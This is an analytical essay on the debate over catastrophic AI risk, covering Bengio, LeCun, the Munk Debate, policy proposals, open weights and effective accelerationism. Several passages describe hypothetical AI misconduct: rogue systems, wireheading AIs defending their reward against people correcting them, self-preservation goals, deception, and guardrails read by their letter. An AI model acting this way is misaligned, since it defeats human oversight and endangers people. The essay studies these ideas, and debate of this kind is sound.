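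Bengio infers from these two premises that somebody could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals on its own. Developers already knew how to train simpler goal-directed systems through reinforcement learning, in which a program receives rewards for success. They would need to combine that training with much greater intelligence. This part of the argument is a forecast about engineering, and it was contestable in 2023, when agents built on language models worked badly.

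Bengio next claims that such a system is potentially rogue unless its goals guarantee that it will avoid harming humanity. He admits that this basically follows from his definitions, since anything smarter than everyone and not reliably benevolent could do terrible harm. The claim shows that such harm is possible, but little about how likely it is. Bengio raises the objection that harm might never follow, and replies that researchers had not found a way to align such systems well enough and that a large difference in power could magnify a small mistake.

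Bengio illustrates misalignment with corporations. Society wants companies to supply useful things without hurting people, but it cannot easily measure that, so it tells them to make profits within the law. A company can satisfy that instruction by polluting and paying the fine, or by lobbying for a weaker law. More powerful companies can find more loopholes. The analogy can also support a calmer conclusion, because antitrust and environmental laws have restrained companies that are much more powerful than any individual. Bengio answers that an AI could be smarter than the largest corporation and would not need human employees, who can understand what they are doing and refuse.

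Bengio thought someone might create a rogue AI deliberately. Once the recipe was public, a person who wanted to kill a large part of humanity could follow it. He doubted that safeguards would reliably stop such a person, and pointed out that users had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months. He contrasted this with nuclear weapons, which require a lot of money and expertise and destroy one city or region at a time.

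An AI could also become dangerous by accident. An army might order an AI to destroy an enemy's computers, and the system might treat people as obstacles to the task. A system asked to fix climate change might design a virus that killed much of the population, because its instructions had not defined harm clearly enough. Or a system might find a way to get its reward without doing the work, and then defend its access to the reward against everyone, including people trying to correct it. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which animals pressed a lever for electrical stimulation of the brain and neglected to eat. Competition among companies and countries could make such accidents more likely by favouring systems with more autonomy.

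Much of the argument that AI could become dangerous by accident rests on instrumental convergence. It has the same weakness as Russell's coffee robot example, because a trained system may not behave like an ideal maximiser. The argument about deliberate misuse is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on a theory of what goals AI systems will develop. It does require that small groups become able to afford dangerous AI, and Bengio assumed that hardware prices would keep falling and that open-source developers would stay close to the state of the art.

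The last step is that one failure may be enough, so Bengio is not reassured that most developers are sensible. He gives no numbers, but a simple calculation illustrates the reasoning. If *n* groups can each build a rogue AI and each has an independent probability *p* of doing so, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1,000 groups and a probability of 0.1% each, that is about 63%.

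However, the formula gives only the chance that a rogue system appears. The system might not succeed, because by the time anyone can build one, other people may have AI systems of similar ability to detect and stop it. LeCun relies on this defence. Whether it works depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on whether the defenders can control their own systems, which is the original problem. The most contested premise of the argument is that a rogue system would overcome such defences, and Bengio said little in May to settle the question.

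Bengio wanted governments to ban powerful AI systems ("say beyond the abilities of GPT-4") that have autonomy and agency, and he wanted international treaties to back the ban. He thought that rivals such as the United States and China might agree, because a rogue AI would threaten both. His more utopian proposals were worldwide mental health care, much less inequality and the abolition of war, so that fewer people would want to destroy humanity. He rejected a world government that watched every citizen, because he thought it would protect its own power at the expense of human rights and would probably not prevent an AI catastrophe.

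### The Munk Debate

LeCun and Bengio debated whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in Toronto on 22 June, at the Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series. Bengio argued that it did, alongside Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that it did not.

Bengio told the audience that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his estimates, and that superhuman AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years. He focused largely on malicious people who might use it. Tegmark argued that human technology had grown more lethal, from sticks to bombs, and that people should be humble and prepare for a catastrophe because nobody could rule one out.

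LeCun agreed that machines would eventually surpass people, but he expected engineers to make them docile and to refuse to build unsafe ones. He compared the chance of extinction to that of an asteroid strike, and said that if bad people built dangerous AI, good people would have better AI. Mitchell did not expect superhuman AI in the foreseeable future. She pointed out that researchers in the 1960s had also believed they were close. She called the fear of extinction ungrounded speculation that took attention away from misinformation and bias.

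The two opponents of the motion, Mitchell and LeCun, disagreed with each other. If Mitchell was right, LeCun's plans for docile superhuman machines were premature, but if LeCun was right, her main reason for dismissing the risk was mistaken. Although LeCun and Bengio argued opposite sides, both expected very capable AI and thought that people had to make it safe. LeCun counted this future safety work as a reason to vote no, while Bengio thought that people would do it only if they first admitted the threat. The motion concerned only how dangerous AI was, but the speakers moved freely between that question and what governments should do about it.

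Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. Accounts of the final vote differ, putting support at 61% or about 63%. The Munk Debates judge the winner by the change in votes, so LeCun and Mitchell won on either figure, though a clear majority still believed the threat was real.

The shift is weak evidence that the motion's opponents had the better arguments. The electronic voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected votes by email. The number of replies is unknown, and people who replied may have differed from those who did not. The larger side could also have lost ground even if both teams were equally convincing, because it had more people to lose. If a share *x* of each camp switches, support for the motion becomes 0.67 − 0.67*x* + 0.33*x*, or 0.67 − 0.34*x*. A drop of four points needs about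 12% of each camp to change sides, and a drop of six points about 18%, which is quite plausible in an audience so open to persuasion. The audience had also come to hear a debate about AI in Toronto, and was not a representative sample of any country's voters.

Two days later Bengio published *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a long set of answers to sceptics. He wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

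### One third of the budget

In October 2023 Bengio, Hinton, Russell and about twenty others moved from warnings to a programme with *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. Science published a revised version in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The group included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who works in Beijing, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They argued that companies were racing to build general systems that could act by themselves, and that research on controlling such systems was far behind. In the Science version they estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety.

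They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. This would include research on making systems honest, understanding how they work internally, and testing them for dangerous abilities before release.

They wanted governments to protect whistleblowers and to require registration of the most capable models, incident reports, and access for outside auditors from the start of a model's development. They also proposed making developers legally liable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. For exceptionally dangerous models, they said, governments should be ready to require licences, limit the systems' autonomy, demand security against state-backed hackers and halt development if worrying abilities appeared.

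"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress," published in *Science*, proposed rules that would tighten automatically when AI reached certain levels of ability and relax if progress slowed. This was easier to defend than a six-month pause. People who expected slow progress could accept such rules more readily, because they would not expect the strictest ones to apply for a long time. The proposal left governments to decide which abilities should count and who would measure them, and someone like LeCun, who objects to regulating research itself, would still reject giving governments the power to halt development.

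Compliance with the demand for one third was also hard to measure. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could reach the target partly by relabelling work it already did. Companies could also abandon voluntary promises of this kind. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superhuman AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024, the month Science published the paper.

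## LeCun's case against catastrophic risk, and the replies

LeCun gave his fullest answer to the warnings of 2023 in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. That summer, Bengio replied to the objections he had met in a year of debates, many of them with LeCun, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. The essay discusses most of the same arguments as the interview, though it was not written as a reply to it.

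LeCun and Bengio disagree about who bears the burden of proof. LeCun told Fridman that stories of catastrophe rely on "a whole bunch of assumptions that are mostly false", and he tried to refute them. Bengio thinks that when extinction is among the possible outcomes, people need very strong evidence before they stop worrying. This resembles Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss justifies any precaution, however unlikely the loss. Bengio answers that the probabilities are not tiny. He cites a survey from December 2023 in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%, though he admits that such numbers are subjective and cannot determine policy alone. His standard makes his task easier, since he only has to show that the risk is more than negligible, but showing that may not be enough to justify a particular law.

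### What language models lack

LeCun's first argument is that LLMs are too limited to justify alarm. He said that intelligent creatures can understand the physical world, remember things over time, reason and plan, and that LLMs can do none of these things or only in a very primitive way.

LeCun blamed the way LLMs work. Given some text, an LLM computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. He argued that people usually work out what they want to say before they choose the words, and that much of this thinking does not involve language. An LLM, in his view, produces one token after another without planning the answer.

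He also compared the amount of data that LLMs and children learn from. An LLM of the time learned from about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes per second. At that rate, the child has received about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes, more than fifty times as much as the LLM. He concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing the world and acting in it. An LLM can pass the bar exam, but it cannot learn to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager can. He said human-level AI would take "at least a decade and probably much more".

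LeCun scorned people who wanted to prepare sooner. When a researcher who had left OpenAI in May 2024 called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people, LeCun replied on X that somebody first needed the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat.

Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold much more knowledge than a byte of video. This seems right, since successive moments of vision are mostly repetition. Children born blind also learn how the world works. The comparison shows that children receive a lot of data, but it doesn't show that they need all of it.

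Bengio agreed with LeCun that the chatbots of 2024 reasoned and planned less well than people and were often inconsistent, and that fixing this might take new breakthroughs. But AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, already planned better than people at that game. He thought the missing step was to combine that kind of planning with GPT-4's knowledge and command of language. Nobody could be sure how long this would take, and laws and treaties often take years or decades. He also argued that AI need not match every human ability to become dangerous. A system as good as the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies and speed up the rest of the work, including robotics.

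Bengio also criticised people who say that AI "just" predicts the next word, arguing that what matters is what a system can do. This reply fits LeCun less well, because he has no objection to prediction. In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he objected to learning from text alone, but he said it was quite possible that intelligence is a particular kind of statistics, and called learning to fill in missing information the best approach available.

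### The object on the table

In the same 2022 interview, LeCun gave a testable example. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object obviously moves with it. LeCun believed that no text in the world explained this, and said that a model trained on text would therefore never learn it, even if it was as powerful as a "GPT 5000".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a year later GPT-4 could do this kind of reasoning "with ease". He made the claim in a footnote and showed no test, but anyone with a chatbot can check it, and current models answer the question without difficulty. GPT-4 differed slightly from the machine LeCun had described, because it could also process images. Transcripts of the interview are now online, so the answer exists in text, and a fair test of newer models should use a different example.

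Even with these reservations, the prediction failed. LeCun may have been right that nobody had written the explanation down, but he was wrong to infer that a model could not work it out from all the texts that mention trays, shelves and moving trains. He makes a similar inference when he compares an LLM's data with a child's, so the failure weakens that argument too.

Aschenbrenner lists LeCun's failed prediction with other sceptics' mistakes to show that one should "never bet against deep learning". The list omits the times when sceptics were right, so it is not a full record of LeCun's predictions. LeCun told Fridman in 2024 that for 12 to 15 years he had heard people claim that human-level AI was just around the corner, and that they had always been wrong. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation published in the journal Dædalus, he also admitted that, after working for at least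 ten years on prediction from video, he was surprised that this kind of learning had succeeded mainly with language.

The results of 2026 make it harder to describe LLM-based systems as unable to reason or plan. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person needs, before a model fails half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) its figure for GPT-4 was about three and a half minutes. By May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it had reached the limit of its method: it put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not measure longer times reliably. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall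 of AI mathematics has fallen!*

ARC-AGI-3 is even more relevant to LeCun's argument, because he had told Fridman that intelligence is a collection of skills plus the ability to learn new ones efficiently, and the test tries to measure that ability. It consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover by acting. People can solve all of them, but the best AI score was around 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects models to the puzzles, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. But LeCun never accepted such tests as a measure of intelligence. When Fridman asked him in 2022 about a general-intelligence test by François Chollet, who created the ARC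 series, he said it was outside his radar and not really relevant in the short term.

LeCun answers that success at such tasks does not amount to human-level intelligence. He relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, that chess and calculus are easy for computers while things people barely notice doing, such as picking up an object, are very hard for them. He said in a talk in Paris that "just scaling up LLMs" would never lead to human-level AI, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, and gave much the same talk in New York in April 2025. In September 2026 he still called LLMs "not a viable path", according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. He had been giving this answer for years before the new results, so he did not invent it to explain them away.

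But the word "just" makes the claim hard to test. Developers now also train their models on images, reward them for solving problems and give them software tools. LeCun can attribute any success to these additions, and his opponents can reply that the additions were enough. Nobody has trained a text-only model on the scale of today's best systems to settle the original question. The three benchmarks do not test whether a machine can learn to drive in 20 hours or clear a dinner table after one demonstration.

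These physical skills may not matter much to the argument about risk. Bengio defines AGI by cognitive tasks and excludes tasks that need physical action. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not need physical skills to do it.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun's second argument, which he had put to Russell in 2019, is that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. This argument would hold even if superhuman machines were close. He repeated it to Fridman, adding that AI systems would not be a species competing with people.

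Russell had answered with the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which would resist being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee. In 2024 LeCun agreed with his critics that LLMs "are not controllable". He expected later systems to be controllable because they would choose their answers by optimising an explicit objective, and engineers could write guardrails into it. One guardrail would tell the system to obey people, and another would tell it to disobey anyone who ordered it to hurt others.

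The concession leaves a gap in his case. He considers LLMs safe because they are weak, and future systems safe because engineers will control them. If LLMs become powerful before anyone replaces them with the kind of system he wants, neither reason applies. His case therefore depends heavily on his forecast that LLMs will stay limited.

Bengio replied that an AI does not need to enjoy power to seek it, because a goal of self-preservation would be enough. Somebody might give it this goal deliberately, and Bengio thinks a small minority of people would welcome AI overlords. The goal might also arise as a side effect of instrumental convergence or of a system's attempt to protect its own reward.

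Bengio doubted that such a machine would be kind to people or bargain with them. He argued that bargains between people or countries work when neither side can be confident of defeating the other, and a superintelligent machine might be confident of winning. He also warned against assuming that AI will share human instincts. LeCun uses the same point to dismiss the fear of domination, but an AI without human instincts may lack mercy as well as ambition, so the point does not favour either of them.

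The disagreement is partly about evidence. Bengio wrote in 2024 that researchers had already detected inclinations towards deception and self-preservation. Finding these behaviours in trained systems counts against LeCun's claim that somebody must build them in, but it does not establish how often they would appear or whether ordinary training could remove them.

### Jet engines

LeCun's third argument is that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. A modern airliner can cross half the world on two engines that run extremely hot for many hours. Engineers spent decades improving the design, he said, and those improvements also made the engines more reliable. Nobody discovered a general principle for making them safe. He saw no need for separate AI safety measures because he thought better AI systems would be safer.

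LeCun expected some guardrails to fail and engineers to correct them, and he did not expect a mathematical proof of safety. He called the idea that a slightly wrong guardrail would kill everyone "ridiculous". He thought there would be time to learn, because superintelligence would not arrive in a single event. Machines would first be about as smart as a cat or a parrot, and people would improve the guardrails as the machines improved.

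Bengio made several objections. One is that companies do not always profit from safety. Drug makers sold thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, and fossil-fuel companies kept selling their products despite the damage to the climate. Another is that AI engineers know much less about how their systems work than an engineer who builds a turbine blade knows about the blade. They design how a system learns and only indirectly how it behaves, and the result is so complex that they struggle to find hidden intentions in it.

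Bengio's most detailed objection concerns the guardrails. Suppose people give an AI a main goal *G* and a safety rule *S*, probably in ordinary language. *S* only approximates what people want, a problem Russell had raised in 2019. This doesn't matter if the AI can easily achieve *G* while respecting every reading of *S*. But if the two conflict, the AI has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it tends to find a reading of *S* that fits the rule's words but not its purpose, as a team of tax lawyers might. People patch laws after companies find loopholes, but Bengio was not sure they would get many chances to do the same with a system smarter than the best lawyers.

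LeCun's method of learning from failures works only if they are small enough to survive and slow enough to correct. Bengio questioned whether they would be slow enough. He thought copies of an AI system that can do AI research could take the technology from human level to far beyond it within months, leaving people little time to learn from the stages in between. LeCun expected years of gradual progress. Neither could point to a precedent for AI improving itself at that level, though developers already use LeCun's approach with present systems.

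Aviation also has regulators, and Bengio cited the US Federal Aviation Administration as an example of how rules based on principles can leave a regulator free to respond to new risks.

### Good AI against bad AI

If someone did build a rogue AI, LeCun expected other AIs to stop it. He described this to Fridman as "my smart AI police against your rogue AI." He argued that many groups would build intelligent systems and some would make safe ones. No group would get far ahead, in his view, because knowledge spreads quickly when employees change jobs, and because others are encouraged to try something once they know it is possible. He said other developers had reproduced AlphaGo within three months.

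Fridman asked about an AI that could persuade people of anything. LeCun replied that it would never reach them, because in future everyone would use the digital world through an AI assistant at least as smart as the attacker's system, and the assistant would recognise the message as spam. He said that each new threat had historically led to a countermeasure, and for this reason he rejected a comparison with nuclear weapons.

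Bengio answered that a well-meaning owner does not guarantee a well-behaved AI. He also doubted that the larger side would necessarily win, because some weapons favour whoever strikes first. His main example was a biological weapon, which an attacker could develop in secret and release everywhere at once, leaving defenders to find a cure while people were dying. Armies rarely use such weapons because the disease could spread to their own side, but a rogue AI would not be at risk from it.

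The spam filter works in LeCun's example because every message has to pass through it. Defenders have no similar point at which to inspect the air that people breathe. LeCun's argument is therefore stronger for propaganda and fraud than for pathogens. Cyberattacks are somewhere in between, since defenders can use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. The rapid spread of knowledge prevents one group from keeping a dangerous lead, but it also soon gives malicious groups the same technology.

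### Open weights and the exchange of October 2023

LeCun's argument about defence is also part of his case for open-weight models, because people need good AI to defend themselves. But his main reason is political. He told Fridman that the concentration of power in proprietary AI was "a much bigger danger than everything else". He argued that if everyone gets information through AI assistants owned by a few companies, those companies will control what people read and hear. Open models would let many groups build assistants for their own languages, cultures and political opinions. He in effect compared this to a free press, asking whether trusting people with the technology was not "what democracy and free speech is all about".

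Open models also have practical advantages. They help outside researchers and small firms, and they free users from depending on a supplier that might raise its prices or close the service. Bengio partly agreed. He thought open models were probably helping safety more than they harmed it in 2024, because they helped researchers and did not yet seem powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

Bengio was worried about releasing the weights of later models. Attackers can find weaknesses more easily when they have the weights, and they can train the model further to restore abilities that its developer suppressed. A company can fix a newly discovered flaw in a closed model for every user, but it can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Bengio asked whether anyone would publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. He also cited a study from EPFL, a Swiss university, that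 found GPT-4 more persuasive than ordinary people when it had personal information about its target, and asked what someone might achieve by training such a system on millions of conversations.

LeCun and Bengio had already argued about this in October 2023, after LeCun called on the "silent majority" of AI scientists who believed in the technology to speak up. His Facebook post drew more than 150 comments, according to VentureBeat. Bengio replied that nobody yet knew how to design safe, powerful AI, and that safety and governance needed major investment. He compared making powerful systems open to giving away dangerous weapons. LeCun answered that a lot of money was already going into making AI safe and reliable, and that researchers should design for safety rather than imagine catastrophes. He rejected the comparison, saying that AI is meant to enhance human intelligence, while weapons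 are meant to cause harm.

Jason Eisner, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who also worked for Microsoft, defended the comparison. Bengio agreed and said that people could not eliminate the risk but could limit the harm by restricting access to powerful systems.

LeCun's reply about purpose is a weak argument about danger, because someone who wants to make a poison does not care what the developer intended the model for. It is a stronger argument about what the public would lose if access were restricted. Restricting access to a general-purpose AI model could deprive students, doctors and small businesses of something useful, whereas restricting access to a bomb deprives the public of very little. The comparison with weapons and the virus example both leave out this loss.

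Bengio's better argument is that elected governments, not chief executives, should decide when a model is too dangerous to publish. He also doubts that open weights do enough to spread power, because few organisations can afford to train the most advanced models. The public would still depend on a few rich companies to keep giving their models away. He proposed requiring these companies to put independent scientists and representatives of the public on their boards, and giving trusted researchers controlled access to the code. This answers part of LeCun's worry about concentrated power, but it requires trust in whoever would choose the board members and researchers.

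### Who gains from the fear

LeCun's last argument is about motives and the history of technology. In a joke that Fridman read aloud during the 2024 interview, an engineer invents the ballpoint pen, and Twitter demands a ban because people could write misinformation with it. Doomers predict the end of society. A pencil tycoon, who illustrates regulatory capture, then agrees that pens are very dangerous because nobody can erase the ink, and asks the government to license pen makers.

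LeCun told Fridman that people had also feared trains and electricity, and recommended the Pessimist Archive, a website that collects old newspaper articles about such fears. These are good examples of false alarms, but they cannot show how often warnings are false, because they leave out the warnings that came true, such as Bengio's example of thalidomide.

Ng made the charge of regulatory capture more bluntly in October 2023. VentureBeat reported that he told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were "lying" about some AI risks to shut down competition and bring in strict regulation. In his newsletter, The Batch, he wrote that his greatest fear was that lobbyists would use exaggerated risks, such as extinction, to get rules passed that would suppress open-source software and crush innovation.

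Hinton objected on X. His departure from Google that May counts against Ng's theory, but some executives could still have exploited a fear that Hinton sincerely held.

LeCun joked that at least one big technology company, his employer Meta, was releasing its models openly and "not lying about AI existential risk". But he distanced himself from Ng's accusation, writing, "Lying is a big word that I haven't used." He thought some technology leaders were genuinely worried but mistaken, and accused them of an "unwarranted superiority complex" that made them think that they, but not the public, could be trusted with AI. The quarrel did not end the friendships, according to VentureBeat. Ng posted a photograph from a party for Hinton's retirement from Google, and LeCun posted one of himself with Hinton and Bengio.

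LeCun's version is easier to defend than Ng's, because regulatory capture does not require anyone to lie. An executive can sincerely fear AI and also prefer a licence that his company can afford but a start-up cannot. The danger may be real even if the rule is bad, so proof of capture would justify rewriting the rule but not ignoring the risk.

Bengio turned the argument about motives against the opponents of regulation. He said the technology lobby had mainly worked to defeat or weaken AI laws in many countries, and that these opponents often had a financial interest in faster AI development. Principle is hard to separate from interest here because limits on open models would have restricted LeCun's own employer, Meta, which gave its models away.

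## The accelerationist movement, from internet posts to a political programme

LeCun opposes slowing AI down because he thinks engineers can manage its dangers. The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) opposed a slowdown because they believed that the physical universe tends to produce more intelligence, and that people should help it do so.

In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, introduced e/acc as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". The name combined "accelerationism" with "effective altruism", a movement in which many feared advanced AI. The first reactions were mixed, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Several users asked what e/acc was, and the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become a buzzword.

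Three other pseudonymous writers helped Jezos launch the movement. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. By then he had founded Extropic, a start-up that designs AI chips, so he also had a commercial interest in faster development.

### Energy, life and markets

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the movement's reasoning, which runs from physics to economic policy and begins with dissipative adaptation, an idea from the physicist Jeremy England. When energy flows steadily through matter, as sunlight does on Earth, the matter may rearrange itself into forms that are good at absorbing the energy and releasing it as heat. This increases entropy, roughly a measure of how spread out energy is. Jezos and bayeslord inferred that the universe "exponentially favors"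 futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy.

Living things capture energy, and their copies capture more, so Jezos and bayeslord treat evolution as a special case of the same process. Intelligence comes next, because it lets organisms find resources much faster than they could through evolution alone. Groups of intelligent agents, such as companies and states, then compete for resources as larger organisms would, and markets direct resources to the more useful groups. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that capitalism is a form of intelligence that finds energy and uses it to make civilisation grow.

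Their case against regulation uses a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which says that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more. They argue that rules reduce variety and so make a society less able to adapt. They add that regulators rely on simple models of a chaotic system, and that information gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy. They conclude that it is better to let markets discover what a new technology is good for.

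The essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* identifies the core of e/acc as the belief that one simple principle of thermodynamics favours ever more complex, intelligent and productive life. The physics that Jezos and bayeslord cite is narrower. They refer to results by Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks, which in simplified form say that

probability of a process ÷ probability of its exact reverse = e^σ,

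where σ is the entropy the process produces, in suitable units. If σ is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. This explains why processes that release a lot of heat rarely run backwards. But the formula compares a process with its own reversal, not with every other possible future. What happens also depends on how easily matter can get from one state to another. A log would release a great deal of energy by burning, yet it can lie in a forest for years without catching fire.

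Fisher's theorem doesn't settle the matter either. Variety helps a population when the bad variants can fail without destroying the others, and Bengio and LeCun disagree about whether advanced AI can fail that way. The argument about regulators' ignorance is stronger and doesn't depend on physics, but it also applies to accelerationists. If society is too chaotic for anyone to predict the effects of a rule, nobody can be sure that faster AI will turn out well.

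### What happens and what ought to happen

Jezos and bayeslord then say that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe", which turns a description into an instruction. Even if physics did favour civilisations that use more energy, it would not follow that such civilisations are good, or that anyone has a duty to build them. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* made this objection with the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that it is the will of the universe for her to die and return her nutrients to the soil.

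Some supporters of e/acc answer that resisting the universe is pointless because people will lose. But an inevitable outcome does not need a movement to promote it, and if people can change the outcome, supporters need a reason to prefer one over another.

Jezos and bayeslord could repair the argument by adding a value they already hold, that intelligence and consciousness should spread to the stars. The argument would then be valid, but it would no longer clearly support speed. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that a civilisation spread across space could last for billions of years, so a short delay would lose a tiny fraction of its value, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who shares e/acc's goal and thinks caution lowers the risk at all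 should therefore accept a long delay.

Jezos and bayeslord can avoid this conclusion because they do not regard the replacement of humans as a loss in itself. They say that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, and Jezos calls himself a post-humanist. They also dismiss the worry that the successors might be "zombies", intelligent machines with no inner experience, because they think conscious beings would outcompete them. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a critical commentary, rejects the accusation that Jezos does not care about consciousness and identifies the claim that conscious beings would win as a central point of disagreement. Jezos and bayeslord offer little evidence for this claim. They suppose that consciousness appears naturally once intelligence passes a certain scale, but nobody has shown this, and if they are wrong, the universe could fill with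 machines that have no inner experience.

### The debt to Nick Land

The idea of capitalism as a form of intelligence comes from Nick Land, a British philosopher who helped lead a group at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Land described capitalism as a force that remakes society for its own purposes and will eventually produce machines that surpass and eliminate humanity. Jezos and bayeslord acknowledge his influence. They too describe technology and capital as joined in a runaway process, but they present it as good for civilisation.

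In the 2010s, a left-wing group of accelerationists hoped to use capitalism's technology, especially the automation of work, to get beyond capitalism. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), a blog post by a member of the earlier accelerationist scene, describes e/acc as "a centrist accelerationism". It quotes Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, calling himself a moderate Democrat and e/acc nonpartisan. The blogger found this funny because earlier accelerationists had wanted to overturn the existing order, while Tan wanted more abundance within it.

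### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen turned these ideas into an argument for a wider audience. He co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In a June 2023 essay, he argued that AI would not want to kill anyone because it is not alive. This resembles LeCun's argument that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October, mostly left the technical question aside.

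The manifesto's first premise is that everything good depends on economic growth. Andreessen lists three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can sustain growth indefinitely, because rich countries' populations are shrinking and resources are limited. He adds that free markets are the best way to develop technology, because the people closest to a problem know more than any central planner. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and the rest goes to everyone else.

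Andreessen considers AI a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire in war. He therefore believes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, "a form of murder". He wants society to abandon the precautionary principle, the idea that people should restrain a technology until they have better evidence that it is safe. His main example is nuclear power, where he thinks excessive caution was perhaps the worst mistake Western society made in his lifetime.

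Andreessen's example of nuclear power is a good one, because coal kills far more people per unit of electricity. His history is less accurate. He says people invented the precautionary principle to stop nuclear power, but it came largely from West German environmental policy in the 1970s, including rules on air pollution. The Nordhaus figure describes how people shared the gains from past inventions, so it cannot show that a particular new invention will produce a gain.

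A more basic problem with the charge of murder is that if people are responsible for deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented, they are also responsible for deaths caused by an AI they released too soon. Critics of the precautionary principle rightly object that it ignores the harm done by inaction, but Andreessen makes the opposite mistake and counts only that harm. In the manifesto, he lists "existential risk" among bad ideas, next to "sustainability" and "tech ethics", but does not try to refute it there.

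404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* noted that Andreessen had "e/acc" in his Twitter name and linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders. He names Jezos, bayeslord and Land among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, along with the Pessimist Archive that LeCun recommends. Andreessen and Jezos agree about how fast technology should advance but disagree about where it leads. Andreessen insists that machines serve people and that humans will always be the masters of technology, while Jezos expects intelligence to move to non-biological forms.

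In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economist Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto, with a few disagreements, as a cure for the gloom of the 2010s. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) objected to the manifesto's list of enemies and cited the fraud trial of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a lesson in what happens without risk management. The example is weak, since the case concerned stolen money rather than a dangerous invention. Andreessen had also denied that his philosophy was political or utopian. Meyer (2023) rejected both denials in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and the events of 2024 supported his view that the philosophy was political.

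### What a year of delay costs

Andreessen does not estimate how many deaths slower AI development would cause, but a hypothetical figure can illustrate his argument. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year, about a tenth of the world total. If a one-year delay changed nothing else, it would lead to 6 million more deaths and have no benefit.

Now suppose that advanced AI might also kill everyone, and that an extra year of safety work lowers the probability of this by *d*. With 8 billion people alive, the delay saves *d* × 8 billion lives in expectation. It saves more than it costs if

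*d* > 6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00075,

or 0.075 percentage points. If a year's work lowered the risk from 5% to 4.9%, the expected gain would be 8 million lives, or 2 million more than the cost.

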